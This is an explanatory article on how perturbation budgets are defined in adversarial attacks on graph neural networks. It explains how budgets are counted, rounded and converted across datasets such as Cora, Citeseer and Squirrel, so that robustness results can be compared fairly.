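# Perturbation budgets in adversarial attacks on graphs: how they are defined and when results can be compared

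## What is a perturbation budget in an attack on graph data?

A perturbation budget, written Δ, is the largest number of changes an attacker may make to a graph to mislead a model that learns from it. The usual change is an edge flip, which adds a link or removes an existing one. To test how well a model withstands such attacks, researchers fix the budget, run an attack algorithm within that limit, and count the predictions that are still correct. A result such as "70% accuracy under attack" means little without knowing how many links the attacker could flip.

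These tests respond to a practical worry. In credit scoring, for instance, a model can learn that a person with links to many creditworthy people is probably creditworthy too. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* that a criminal can exploit this rule with little effort by making the right connections on a social network.

### Graphs, and models that average over neighbours

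A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. A node's degree is the number of edges it has. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. A standard test case is Cora, a citation network with 2,708 papers, 5,429 links and seven subject classes. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) ignored the direction of the citations and wrote the links as an adjacency matrix A, a square table with one row and one column per paper that holds a 1 where two papers share a link and a 0 elsewhere. Each paper also has 1,433 features, which are numbers that record its words. The task, node classification, is to predict the class of every paper from the features, the links and a few known labels. Kipf and Welling used 20 labelled papers per class for training.

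Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the standard example of a graph neural network (GNN). Each layer computes

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(Â H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾),

where H⁽ˡ⁾ holds the numbers for all nodes at layer l (at the start, the features), W⁽ˡ⁾ holds weights learned in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Â is the adjacency matrix with a link from every node to itself, each entry scaled down according to the degrees of the two nodes it joins. Multiplying by Â amounts to a weighted average: every node receives a blend of its own numbers and those of its neighbours.

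Averaging over neighbours helps when linked papers tend to share a subject, but it also makes the model vulnerable to false links. For example, suppose five papers have links 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. Papers 1 to 3 are about neural networks, and papers 4 and 5 are about learning theory. A simplified model scores each paper for theoretical vocabulary and assigns it to "theory" if the unweighted average of its score and its neighbours' scores exceeds 0.5. Paper 5 scores 0.8 and its only neighbour, paper 4, scores 0.6, so the average is 0.7 and the prediction is correct. If an attacker adds a false link from paper 5 to paper 1, which scores 0, the average drops to 1.4/3, or about 0.47, and the prediction is wrong, even though the text of paper 5 has not changed.

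The changed link does not have to touch the target. A GCN with two layers averages over neighbours twice, so its prediction for a node depends on everything within two steps. Removing the link 3–4 would leave paper 5 with its one neighbour but still change the information it receives from that neighbour. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) traces this weakness to the fact that the nodes of a graph are not independent samples, whereas the photographs in a collection roughly are.

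### Who attacks what, and when

An evasion attack changes the graph after the model is trained, leaving its weights unchanged, while a poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so the model learns from the corrupted version. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), which introduced the widely used attack Nettack, considered poisoning the more realistic case for node classification. The nodes to be classified are usually in the same graph as the training nodes, so the model is trained on the graph the attacker has changed. Poisoning is also harder to compute, because each candidate change implies retraining the model.

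Attacks also differ in their aim. A local attack uses its budget to change the prediction for one chosen node. It may flip edges at that node or, if the attacker controls only other nodes, such as other accounts or papers, act through its neighbours. A global attack uses one shared budget to cause errors on many nodes, so the attacker has to choose which nodes to use it on. Attacks on images have no real counterpart to this shared budget. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) observe in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that each image is attacked alone, with its own budget, which resembles the local case.

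Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. An adaptive attack is designed against the model under test, including any defence built into it. A transfer attack computes its flips on one model and applies them to another. It often works, because different models tend to share weaknesses, and it suits an attacker who cannot inspect the target model. Such an attacker trains a substitute model, called a surrogate, on the same data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) classes this as a gray-box attack, which falls between full access to the model and none.

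### The attack as an optimisation problem

All these variants fit one template. Write A for the clean adjacency matrix, A′ for the altered one, X for the features and f_θ for a model with weights θ. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(f_θ(A′, X)) over all graphs A′ with ‖A′ − A‖₀ ≤ 2Δ.

θ is constant in an evasion attack, while in a poisoning attack it results from training on A′, so the attacker's optimisation problem contains the training problem. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) uses this same constraint for both versions.

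The L0 count ‖A′ − A‖₀ is the number of entries in which A′ and A differ. If the attacker adds the link 1–5 to the graph of five papers and removes the link 3–4, the adjacency matrix changes as follows.

| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 → 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

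Four entries differ, so the L0 count is 4. The attacker made only two edge flips, but each appears twice in the matrix. For example, the link between papers 1 and 5 has an entry in row 1 and another in row 5. The constraint includes a factor of 2 for this reason, so with Δ = 2 this graph is exactly at the limit. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) avoid the doubling in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* by listing each pair of nodes once. For a graph of N nodes, they use a string of N(N−1)/2 zeros and ones, where a 1 marks a flipped pair, and limit the sum of the string.

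A graph with five nodes has ten pairs of nodes. With a budget of one flip, an attacker can reach 11 graphs, including the clean one. With a budget of two, the attacker can reach 56. Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of nodes, and there are about 6.7 trillion ways to choose two of those pairs. Checking every possible graph soon becomes infeasible, so practical attacks use approximate searches.

Greedy attacks such as Nettack score the candidate flips, make the best one, and repeat until the budget runs out. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that a greedy attack at a large budget therefore contains an attack for every smaller budget. Greedy attacks also tend to be weaker than the algorithm Xu and colleagues introduced, which lets each flip take any value between 0 and 1. This algorithm improves the values step by step along the gradient of the loss and scales them back whenever their sum exceeds the budget.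 It then treats the values as probabilities, draws several random sets of flips, and keeps the most damaging set that is within the budget.

### Why there has to be a limit

Without a limit, the attacker could replace the graph with an entirely different one. In the five-paper example, ten flips are enough to reach any of the 1,024 possible graphs, and five are enough to delete every link. On Cora, 5,429 flips would delete every citation link, and that is only 0.15% of the possible flips. If the altered graph has nothing in common with the original, an error on it doesn't show a fault in the model. Zügner and colleagues introduced Δ to keep the attacker from modifying the graph completely. Dai and colleagues state a more general requirement, that the attacker should fool the classifier without changing the true label.

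Budgets also matter for testing claims of robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide written mainly with image classifiers in mind, that such a claim is testable only if it comes with a stated limit on the attacker. Without that limit, either no experiment can refute the claim or a trivial one can.

A limit on changes is easier to interpret for images than for graphs. A common rule for images is that no pixel may change by more than some small amount, and anyone can compare the two pictures to check that they still show the same thing. Pixel values can change by arbitrarily little, but an edge in a graph is either there or not, so the smallest possible change is one whole edge. Nobody can tell whether a graph of several thousand nodes has been altered by looking at a drawing of it, either. Zügner and colleagues gave both of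 these reasons for doubting that a budget alone keeps an attack unnoticeable, and added a test on the degree distribution.

The L0 count has nonetheless become the de facto standard, as Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) note in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, but they are uneasy about it because it treats all flips alike. Most nodes in real graphs have few links, so even a small budget can remove all the original neighbours of many nodes. Among the five papers, removing link 4–5 and removing link 1–3 each count as one flip, but the first leaves paper 5 with no neighbours, while the second leaves paper 3 with two of its three.

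### An attack gives only an upper bound

A model's robustness at budget Δ is its accuracy on the worst graph that the budget allows. An attack produces one graph within the budget, but not necessarily the worst one. The adversarial accuracy, which is the share of test nodes that the model still classifies correctly on that graph, is therefore an upper bound on its robustness, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound.

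*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) shows how loose the bound can be. It compares seven attacks with the same budget of one edge flip per target. Each run targeted 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly, chosen to cover high and low degrees and both confident and uncertain predictions. Against a GCN on Cora, in the evasion setting, the weakest attack caused errors on 13.2% of the targets and the strongest on 32.1%. Much of that gap comes from one deliberately naive baseline, which uses no gradients; the other six attacks lie between 26% and 32%. On Squirrel, a graph in which links mostly join nodes of different classes, the naive baseline is no longer the outlier. Nettack misled the GCN on 1.9% of the targets, and PR-BCD, devised by Geisler and colleagues, on 69.9%. An experimenter who ran only Nettack would have concluded that a single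 flip has little effect there.

If the budget is one edge flip at a target node, a program can find the best flip against a fixed model by trying them all. A target in Cora has only 2,707 possible partners. Mujkanovic and colleagues included a brute-force attack of this sort in their local experiments, trying all single flips at each step. With two or more flips, this attack may miss the best combination, because the best pair of flips need not contain the best single flip.

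Global attacks can also fall short because of the loss they maximise. Geisler and colleagues found that many use the average cross-entropy, which can keep rising while accuracy stays the same, because the attack concentrates its flips on nodes that the model already misclassifies. Losses that focus on nodes near the decision boundary could double the attack's strength with the same budget.

Defences widen the gap further, since a transfer attack may use its budget on edges that the defence discards. SVD-GCN, one of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues examined, replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified approximation before the GCN uses it. This filters out most of the edges that Nettack adds, so the defence looks strong against Nettack. An adaptive attack that favoured edges likely to survive the filter reduced accuracy to 24% in one setting and 9% in another. Most of the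 seven defences were little or no better than an undefended GCN. Ngo and colleagues, however, report only marginal differences between PR-BCD run on a fixed surrogate and PR-BCD run directly on the defended model, but they did not study attacks designed to get around a particular defence, like the one that broke SVD-GCN.

A lower bound on accuracy under attack requires a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) limits the attack with a list of edges that may change, a budget Δ for the whole graph, and a further budget for each node. The task is then to compute the smallest lead that the predicted class can have over any other class on a graph within these limits. If that lead is positive, the prediction is safe. Suppose that, with each node attacked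 separately, the best known attack leaves 60% of the test nodes correctly classified and certificates cover 45%. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack then lies between these figures, and for the other 15% of nodes it is unknown whether a successful attack exists.

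## In what units are budgets stated, and what exactly is counted?

The budget Δ in the attacker's optimisation problem is a whole number, but researchers often report it as a rule, such as "5% of the edges". To recover the number of flips, a reader has to know which edges the researchers counted and how they rounded. The table applies the five main forms of the rule to Citeseer, a citation network whose largest connected component has 2,110 papers and 3,757 edges, or to one paper in it with three edges. N is the number of nodes, m the number of edges and d the degree of the target. Values in the last column are rounded down.

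| Form | Formula | Example | Edge flips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | Δ = k | k = 5 | 5 |
| Fraction of all edges | Δ = εm | ε = 5% | 187 |
| Fraction of the target's degree | Δ = εd | ε = 100%, d = 3 | 3 |
| Degree plus a constant | Δ = d + c | c = 2, d = 3 | 5 |
| Fraction of all node pairs | Δ = qN(N−1)/2 | q = 0.01% | 222 |

The simplest budget is a fixed number of changes. Dai and colleagues allowed a single edge deletion when they attacked nodes in a financial transaction network of 2.5 million nodes, a budget that Geisler and colleagues later called tiny. Ngo and colleagues allowed each attack one to five changes per target.

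The budget for a global attack is usually a fraction of all edges. Zügner and Günnemann used this form in 2019. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) adopted it as the most common setting for its public leaderboards, where the number of edges an attacker modifies must be below a set fraction of the total.

When an attack targets a single node, the budget often depends on the node's degree d, since nodes with many links are harder to attack. Zügner and colleagues allowed d + 2 changes in 2018. Geisler and colleagues set the budget Δ to εd, with ε at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and Mujkanovic and colleagues went up to 200% of the degree. The d + 2 budget shrinks relative to the degree as the degree grows, from 300% for a node with one link to 120% for ten links and 102% for a hundred.

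A percentage of node pairs allows far more changes than the same percentage of edges, because hardly any pairs in a real graph are connected. On Citeseer, 5% of the edges is about 0.008% of the pairs. A budget of 1% of the pairs would allow 22,249 flips, nearly six times the number of existing edges.

Anyone who knows N, m and d can convert between these forms. A global budget, however, has no local equivalent. Ngo and colleagues restore the clean graph after each target, so 50 targets with five flips each add up to 250 flips, but no graph contains more than five. A global attack with a budget of 250 makes all its flips in one graph. Zügner and Günnemann had to account for this difference when they compared their global attack with Nettack, which is local. For each flip in the global budget, they drew a random unlabelled node and ran Nettack against it. Both attacks then made the same number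 of flips, but Nettack could not choose where to concentrate them because its targets were random.

### Nettack adds edges and features together

The 2018 budget of Zügner and colleagues covers more than edges. They required

Σᵤ Σᵢ |Xᵤᵢ − X′ᵤᵢ| + Σᵤ<ᵥ |Aᵤᵥ − A′ᵤᵥ| ≤ Δ,

where the first sum runs over all features i of all nodes u, and the second over all pairs of nodes. In their version of the citation network Cora, called Cora-ML, a feature records whether a word occurs in the abstract of a paper. Adding a word to an abstract therefore costs as much as adding a link. A target with three links has a budget of five, which the attacker could use for five edge flips, or for three flips and two words.

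Nettack's split between edge and feature changes is determined as it runs. At each step, it compares the best available edge change with the best available feature change and makes the one that raises its surrogate model's loss more. A reader can conclude from Δ = 5 only that the attack flipped at most five edges. The split also varies within the 2018 results. Zügner and colleagues tested three models, and they changed only edges when attacking DeepWalk because it does not use features. Ngo and colleagues define their budget with the same sum, but their main experiments also attack only the structure.

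A budget can count a changed word the same as a changed link, but the two may not do equal damage. Zügner and colleagues found that, on the surrogate model, edge changes did more damage than feature changes and combining them did the most, with about three changes enough to cause an error. Zügner and Günnemann found no such benefit from combining them when they tested their own attack on Citeseer. With a total budget of 10%, edge flips alone raised the error rate of a GCN from 28.5% to 38.6%, while an attack that could also change features raised it to only 37.2%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be noise.

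Zügner and Günnemann attributed the weaker result to counting feature and edge changes equally against the budget, and suggested that future work should count them differently. Equal counting can't be the whole explanation, because an attacker who may change both features and edges can still choose to change only edges, so a perfect attack would never do worse with the wider choice. If the drop is real, the greedy search must have overestimated the benefit of some feature changes.

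Counting edge and word changes at different rates would make the budget a weighted sum, such as one unit per edge and a tenth of a unit per word. Without agreed weights, a mixed budget cannot be converted exactly into edge flips.

### Metattack and the 1, 5 and 10 percent convention

Metattack, the global poisoning attack of Zügner and Günnemann, changes only edges in the main experiments. They set Δ to 5% of the edges in the original graph and gave results for 1% and 10% in an appendix. On Cora-ML, which has 7,981 edges in their version, budgets of 1%, 5% and 10% allow about 80, 399 and 798 edge flips. A GCN trained on the clean graph misclassified 16.6% of the unlabelled nodes. The attack variant with the best average rank at 5% raised this to 17.0%, 24.5% and 34.5% at the three budgets.

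Those percentages came with two further conditions. The attack could not remove a node's last edge, and the altered graph had to pass the Nettack paper's degree distribution test. Zügner and Günnemann found that the test hardly weakened their attack on Citeseer. Mujkanovic and colleagues, who ran global attacks with budgets of up to 15% of the edges, limited only the number of flips. So "5% of the edges" allows more graphs in their experiments than in the 2019 ones, even when the number of flips is the same.

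### One edge, two matrix entries

An attack with Δ edge flips on an undirected graph changes 2Δ entries of the adjacency matrix. Authors account for this differently, so their budget formulas can differ by a factor of two even when their experiments allow the same number of flips.

The formula above, from Zügner and colleagues, counts each pair once because it requires u < v. Zügner and Günnemann first write the limit as ‖A − Â‖₀ ≤ Δ, where Â is their symbol for the altered matrix, then add in parentheses that the limit is really 2Δ for a symmetric graph. Their pseudocode uses 2Δ. Mujkanovic and colleagues put 2Δ in the constraint from the start.

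Under the definition of Geisler and colleagues, a budget of 5% on Cora-ML allows 399 edge flips, the same number as under the definition of Mujkanovic and colleagues. When the graph is undirected, Geisler and colleagues' algorithm searches only one triangle of the matrix, so each entry it selects stands for a whole edge. Their constraint is easy to misread because they describe its limit, Δ, as the number of altered entries in the matrix. Taken literally, that would allow 399 entries, or 199 complete edges, which is only 2.5% of the links.

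Directed graphs need no factor of two, because a link from node 3 to node 7 and a link from 7 to 3 each have their own entry. Geisler and colleagues ran some of their largest experiments on directed graphs, where Δ is the correct right-hand side. The sum over u < v would miss every change to a link from a higher-numbered node to a lower-numbered one. Ngo and colleagues define their edges as directed but still use that sum, which makes sense only if they treat the graphs as undirected.

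The same factor of two can also affect the edge count from which a percentage budget is calculated. PyTorch Geometric, the library in which Ngo and colleagues built their models, stores an undirected edge as two directed ones. If a program sets the number of flips to 5% of the stored edges, the attacker can change 10% of the links. The program has to halve the stored count first. Code that sums the entries of a symmetric adjacency matrix also has to halve its total, which is 2m.

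### Which graph supplies the denominator?

Many citation networks are disconnected, so researchers often keep only the largest connected component, the largest set of nodes in which a path joins every pair. Zügner and colleagues did this for all their graphs. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) lists larger versions of these graphs under the same names.

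| Graph | Version | Nodes | Edges | 5% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Lan and Yuan | 3,327 | 4,732 | 236 |
| Citeseer | Largest component | 2,110 | 3,757 | 187 |
| Cora-ML | Lan and Yuan | 2,995 | 8,416 | 420 |
| Cora-ML | Largest component | 2,810 | 7,981 | 399 |

The choice of version matters more for Citeseer, where the largest component has 37% fewer nodes and 21% fewer edges than the full graph. If someone computed a budget of 5% of the edges from the full graph and then attacked the largest component, the budget would be 6.3% of that component's edges. Researchers also don't always use the same kind of version for both datasets. Geisler and colleagues report about 2,800 nodes for Cora-ML and 3,300 for Citeseer, which suggests that they used the largest component of Cora-ML and the full Citeseer graph.

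Cora and Cora-ML are also easy to confuse. Zügner and colleagues report results on Cora-ML under the heading "Cora". The Cora dataset that Kipf and Welling use has 5,429 links, so a 5% budget allows 271 flips, about a third fewer than on the largest component of Cora-ML.

The dataset summary in the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues appears to mix versions of the same datasets. It gives Cora 2,708 nodes and 5,069 edges, and Citeseer 3,327 nodes and 3,668 edges. The node counts match the full graphs, but the edge counts are too low for those graphs. Citeseer's edge count is even slightly below the 3,757 that Zügner and colleagues found in its largest component. The edge counts most likely come from the largest components.

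This doesn't affect the benchmark's budgets, which are fixed counts of one to five, but it would affect anyone who used the summary to convert them or to set a percentage. For Citeseer, 5% of the listed edges is 183 flips, compared with 236 for the full graph.

The denominator can also be unclear when the attacker sees only part of the graph. In one experiment, Zügner and Günnemann gave their attack a subgraph with 30% of the nodes, then transferred its flips to the complete graph. They report the results after "10% changes" without saying whether this means 10% of the subgraph's edges or of all edges. The second reading allows far more flips, all within the part the attacker can see.

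### Fractions of a flip

A percentage budget rarely comes out as a whole number of flips, but for a global attack the rounding hardly matters. On Cora-ML, a 5% budget is 399.05 flips. Metattack's pseudocode continues while the number of changed entries is below 2Δ, so it would stop at 400 flips if Δ is not rounded first, and at 399 if Δ is rounded down.

In a local attack, rounding can determine whether the attacker may change any edges at all. Mujkanovic and colleagues give the example of a node with ten neighbours, where a relative budget of 70% lets the attacker change seven edges. This example needs no rounding, but the budgets for many of their targets would. They drew 20 targets from each of six degree groups, and the table shows what a budget of 25% would mean for a typical node in each group.

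| Degree | 25% of degree | Rounded down | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Rounding down would make half of the 120 targets immune, because the attacker would have no flips. Rounding up would allow one flip at a node with a single link, which is 100% of its degree.

Geisler and colleagues avoid both outcomes by attacking only nodes with a budget of at least one flip, so which nodes are eligible depends on ε. A target needs at least four links at ε = 0.25, two at 0.5 and one at 1. Their attack fooled a GCN on 38%, 65% and 96% of the targets in Cora-ML at these three budgets. Some of that rise may come from the change in targets, because the larger budgets include nodes with fewer links, which are easier to attack. Isolating the effect of the budget would require attacking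 the same nodes at every budget.

### A budget that holds on average

PR-BCD and the algorithm of Xu and colleagues both search over flip probabilities. During the search, Δ limits only the expected number of flips, so a graph sampled from these probabilities can have more or fewer than Δ flips.

Suppose Δ = 1 and the search ends with ten candidate edges, each with a probability of 0.1. The expected number of flips is one, but about 35% of the random draws contain no flips, 39% contain one, and 26% contain two or more. The attack discards draws that exceed the limit, but the graph it keeps may well contain fewer than Δ flips. A reported budget is therefore an upper limit, and two attacks with the same budget may have changed different numbers of edges.

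The number of flips would lose its meaning if an experimenter skipped the final draw and tested the model on the probabilities themselves. Something similar happened in an early test of the defence SVD-GCN by its own developers. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, the attack started from Nettack's flips but ended with a dense matrix of fractional weights, which severely violates an ordinary limit on flips. Almost any pair of nodes could then have a small change, and no whole number Δ describes the result.

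### Injected nodes

In a node injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes and leaves the existing nodes and edges unchanged, as when a fraudster opens fake accounts. Such an attack needs more than one limit. Lan and Yuan set three: the number of new nodes, the number of edges at each new node, and the total number of active features (entries above zero) across the new nodes. The edge limit includes a compulsory edge to the target. In their experiments, the attacker gets one new node with one edge for each target.

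The edge part of this budget is easy to convert to a total. Injected nodes in this setup have no links to each other, so the maximum number of new edges is the number of injected nodes times the edges allowed at each. If the new node is treated as already present in the clean graph, without links or features, the attack by Lan and Yuan amounts to one edge flip plus the features it switches on. The budget that Zügner and colleagues used for Nettack adds edge and feature changes together, so a node with one edge and 20 active features would count as 21 changes.

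A budget of "one edge" can leave out much of what the attacker controls. Lan and Yuan's attacker also chooses the features of the node at the other end of the edge, while an attacker who flips an edge has to choose among existing nodes. Lan and Yuan report an error rate close to 94% on the citation network Pubmed. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, the best attack with a single edge flip misled a GCN on 36% of the targets in Pubmed. The gap between these results doesn't isolate the effect of the features, because the experiments also differ in their targets and Lan and Yuan let the attacker query the model under attack.

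The feature limit is less firm than the other two. Lan and Yuan define it as a count of active entries, but in training they penalise the sum of the entries, each of which can take any value between 0 and 1. Fifty active entries of 0.1 add up to only 5. A penalty also discourages large sums without ruling them out. Unless a later step rounds the entries and enforces the limit, the budget applied to the attack is not exactly the one in the definition.

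Zheng and colleagues cap the number of injected nodes and the edges per node, but for features they restrict the range of values and not how many may differ from zero. In their example code, the attacker may add 20 nodes with 20 edges each, for up to 400 new edges, and every feature must lie between −0.9 and 0.9. An attacker who can set every feature within a range has different options from one who can fully switch on a few features, and no formula converts one limit into the other. The attacker also uses the same 20 nodes against the whole test set at once, whereas Lan and Yuan allow a new node for every target.

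*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) uses a third kind of limit. It represents the links between existing and injected nodes as a matrix and requires the sum of the squared entries to be at most Δ². If every entry is 0 or 1, this sum is the number of new edges, so Δ = 5 permits up to 25 edges.

The equivalence no longer holds when weights can be fractional. If an attacker injects one node into a graph of 100 nodes with Δ = 1, it can add one link of weight 1 or a link of weight 0.1 to each of the 100 original nodes, since 100 × 0.1² is also 1. For a simplified linear model, Kohli and Sikdar prove that the most damaging perturbation has weights proportional to an eigenvector of a matrix computed from the model's data. Such a vector usually has many non-zero entries, so the optimum spreads the budget over many weak links, with no known conversion to a number of edge flips.

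They also apply the limit to a version of the adjacency matrix in which each entry is scaled down according to the degrees of its two nodes. In this version, the amount counted for even an ordinary link varies. A link between nodes of degrees dᵤ and dᵥ adds 1/(dᵤdᵥ) to the sum, so links to well-connected nodes use less of the budget.

### Rewiring

An attack can also rewire a link by moving one of its ends to another node. In the graph of five papers, replacing the link 3–4 with 3–5 is one rewiring, which consists of two edge flips and changes four entries of the adjacency matrix. The graph still has five links and paper 3 keeps its degree, but paper 4 loses a link and paper 5 gains one.

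To preserve every degree, an attacker has to exchange the ends of two links at once. For example, replacing 1–2 and 4–5 with 1–4 and 2–5 is a single swap but requires four flips.

An attack with K rewirings is therefore always possible with a budget of 2K flips. Limiting rewirings to 5% of the edges allows flips equal to 10% of the edges, which on Cora-ML means 798 flips instead of 399. But an attack with 2K flips can't always be done with K rewirings, because all the flips may be additions. Strong attacks come close to this. About 81% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were additions, whereas rewiring would force an even split between additions and deletions. Comparing the two kinds of attack at the same number of flips puts them on the same scale, but the attacker who rewires still has fewer graphs to choose from.

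### A budget for each graph

Some models make one prediction for a whole graph, such as a property of a molecule. Their datasets contain many graphs, and the attacker changes each one separately. If the budget is a fraction ε of the edges, it is computed for each graph as Δ = εm, where m is the number of edges in that graph.

Rounding is a problem again for small graphs. At 5%, a molecule with 40 bonds has a budget of two flips, while one with 18 bonds has a budget of 0.9. Rounding down would give every molecule with fewer than 20 bonds a budget of zero, so the average over the dataset would mix attacked molecules with untouched ones. A minimum of one flip would avoid this, but in a six-atom ring with six bonds, one flip is 17% of the edges.

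A budget stated as a fraction of node pairs can allow many more changes than the same fraction of edges. A molecule with 20 atoms and 21 bonds has 190 pairs of atoms, so a budget of 5% of the pairs, rounded down, allows nine flips, or 43% of the number of bonds. Converting such results into edge fractions requires the number of nodes and edges in every graph. Dataset averages are not enough, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes and each graph's budget is rounded separately.

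Kohli and Sikdar also test their injection attack on whole-graph tasks, including regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Their limit on squared weights applies to these tasks too, and it converts into a number of edges under the same condition.

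## Does the same percentage of edges mean the same attack on different graphs?

No, a fixed percentage allows more flips per node when a graph has more edges per node. A budget of 5% of the edges allows about one flip for every eleven nodes on Cora, but two flips for every node on Squirrel, a network of linked Wikipedia pages.

### Converting a percentage into flips per node

On a graph with N nodes and m edges, a relative budget ε allows Δ = εm flips. Each edge has two ends, so the degrees of all the nodes add up to 2m, and the average degree is d̄ = 2m/N. The number of flips per node is therefore

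Δ/N = εm/N = εd̄/2.

When the budget is a fixed percentage of edges, the number of edge flips allowed per node depends only on the average degree. A graph with ten times as many nodes and edges allows ten times as many flips, but the same number per node.

The table shows the formula's results for six graphs at ε = 5%, using node and edge counts from Ngo and colleagues. Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia pages, and the other four are citation networks. The calculation treats each listed edge as undirected.

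| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Average degree | Flips at 5% | Flips per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 3,668 | 2.2 | 183 | 0.06 |
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,069 | 3.7 | 253 | 0.09 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,325 | 4.5 | 2,216 | 0.11 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 13.8 | 58,312 | 0.34 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 36,101 | 31.7 | 1,805 | 0.79 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 217,073 | 83.5 | 10,854 | 2.09 |

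The attacker gets 43 times as many flips on Squirrel as on Cora. Squirrel has only about twice as many nodes, so most of the gap comes from its average degree, which is 22 times as high. Citeseer's edge count is uncertain, but using its largest component would allow 0.09 flips per node instead of 0.06, a small change compared with the 22-fold difference in degree.

Each flip changes the links of two nodes, so the 253 flips on Cora can change the links of at most 506 nodes, or 19% of the nodes. The attack can affect the other nodes only through their neighbours. On Squirrel, the same percentage of edges would let the attacker change four links at every node. To make as many flips per node on Cora, the attacker would need a budget of 111% of its edges.

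### Other rules move the mismatch elsewhere

A fixed count or a fraction of node pairs doesn't solve the problem. The next table compares four rules on Cora and Squirrel.

| Budget | Graph | Flips | Share of edges | Flips per node | Share of node pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of edges | Cora | 253 | 5% | 0.09 | 0.007% |
| 5% of edges | Squirrel | 10,854 | 5% | 2.09 | 0.080% |
| 250 flips | Cora | 250 | 4.9% | 0.09 | 0.007% |
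| 250 flips | Squirrel | 250 | 0.12% | 0.05 | 0.002% |
| 0.1% of node pairs | Cora | 3,665 | 72% | 1.35 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% of node pairs | Squirrel | 13,523 | 6.2% | 2.60 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 flips per node | Cora | 271 | 5.3% | 0.1 | 0.007% |
| 0.1 flips per node | Squirrel | 520 | 0.24% | 0.1 | 0.004% |

The budget rule can change which graph faces the larger attack. With a budget of 250 flips, the attacker has almost twice as many flips per node on Cora as on Squirrel. With a budget of 0.1% of node pairs, the attacker has more flips per node on Squirrel but can change a far larger share of the edges on Cora.

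Budgets on two graphs can match in share of edges, flips per node and share of node pairs only if the graphs have the same number of nodes N and the same number of edges m. Suppose the budgets Δ₁ and Δ₂ match in share of edges and flips per node, so that Δ₁/m₁ = Δ₂/m₂ and Δ₁/N₁ = Δ₂/N₂. Dividing the second equation by the first gives m₁/N₁ = m₂/N₂, so the graphs have the same average degree. Flips per node divided by the share of node pairs is always (N − 1)/2, so matching those two quantities requires the same N. Graphs with the same N and the same average degree also have the same m.

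Budgets set as a fraction of node pairs are especially awkward for large graphs, because the number of flips per node grows with the number of nodes. Flipping a fraction q of the pairs in a graph with N nodes means q(N − 1)/2 flips per node. On ogbn-arxiv, 0.1% of the pairs would be about 14 million flips, which is 85 per node and 12 times the number of existing edges.

### One flip matters less at a well-connected node

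The best argument for percentages is that one flip affects a node less when the node has many links. In a simplified GCN that averages equally over a node and its neighbours, a false neighbour added to a node of degree d has a weight of 1/(d + 2). That is 17% for a node with four links and 1.2% for a node with 83. Giving both graphs the same number of flips per node would therefore make the attack on Squirrel weaker in this respect.

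A percentage budget adjusts for a graph's size and average degree. If the budget is a fraction ε of the edges and the average degree is d̄, an attacker who spreads the flips evenly changes εd̄ edges at the average node, because each flip affects two nodes. The average node has d̄ edges, so the changes amount to a fraction ε of its neighbourhood on every graph.

Experiments within single graphs support the correction. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) estimated how large a change each target in Cora and Citeseer could withstand, and found that higher-degree nodes were harder to push across the decision boundary. In poisoning tests on Citeseer, Cora and PubMed, Ngo and colleagues found that attacks misled undefended models on only 5% to 28% of the highest-degree targets.

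The pattern doesn't hold consistently across graphs. In the same benchmark, the strongest single-flip attack misled a GCN on more than twice as many targets in Squirrel as in Cora, although Squirrel is far denser. Averaged over all seven attacks and four undefended models, a single flip misled the model on 34.0% of the targets in the two Wikipedia graphs and 27.8% in the three citation networks. With five flips, the citation networks had the higher rate, at 52.2% compared with 46.9% for the Wikipedia graphs.

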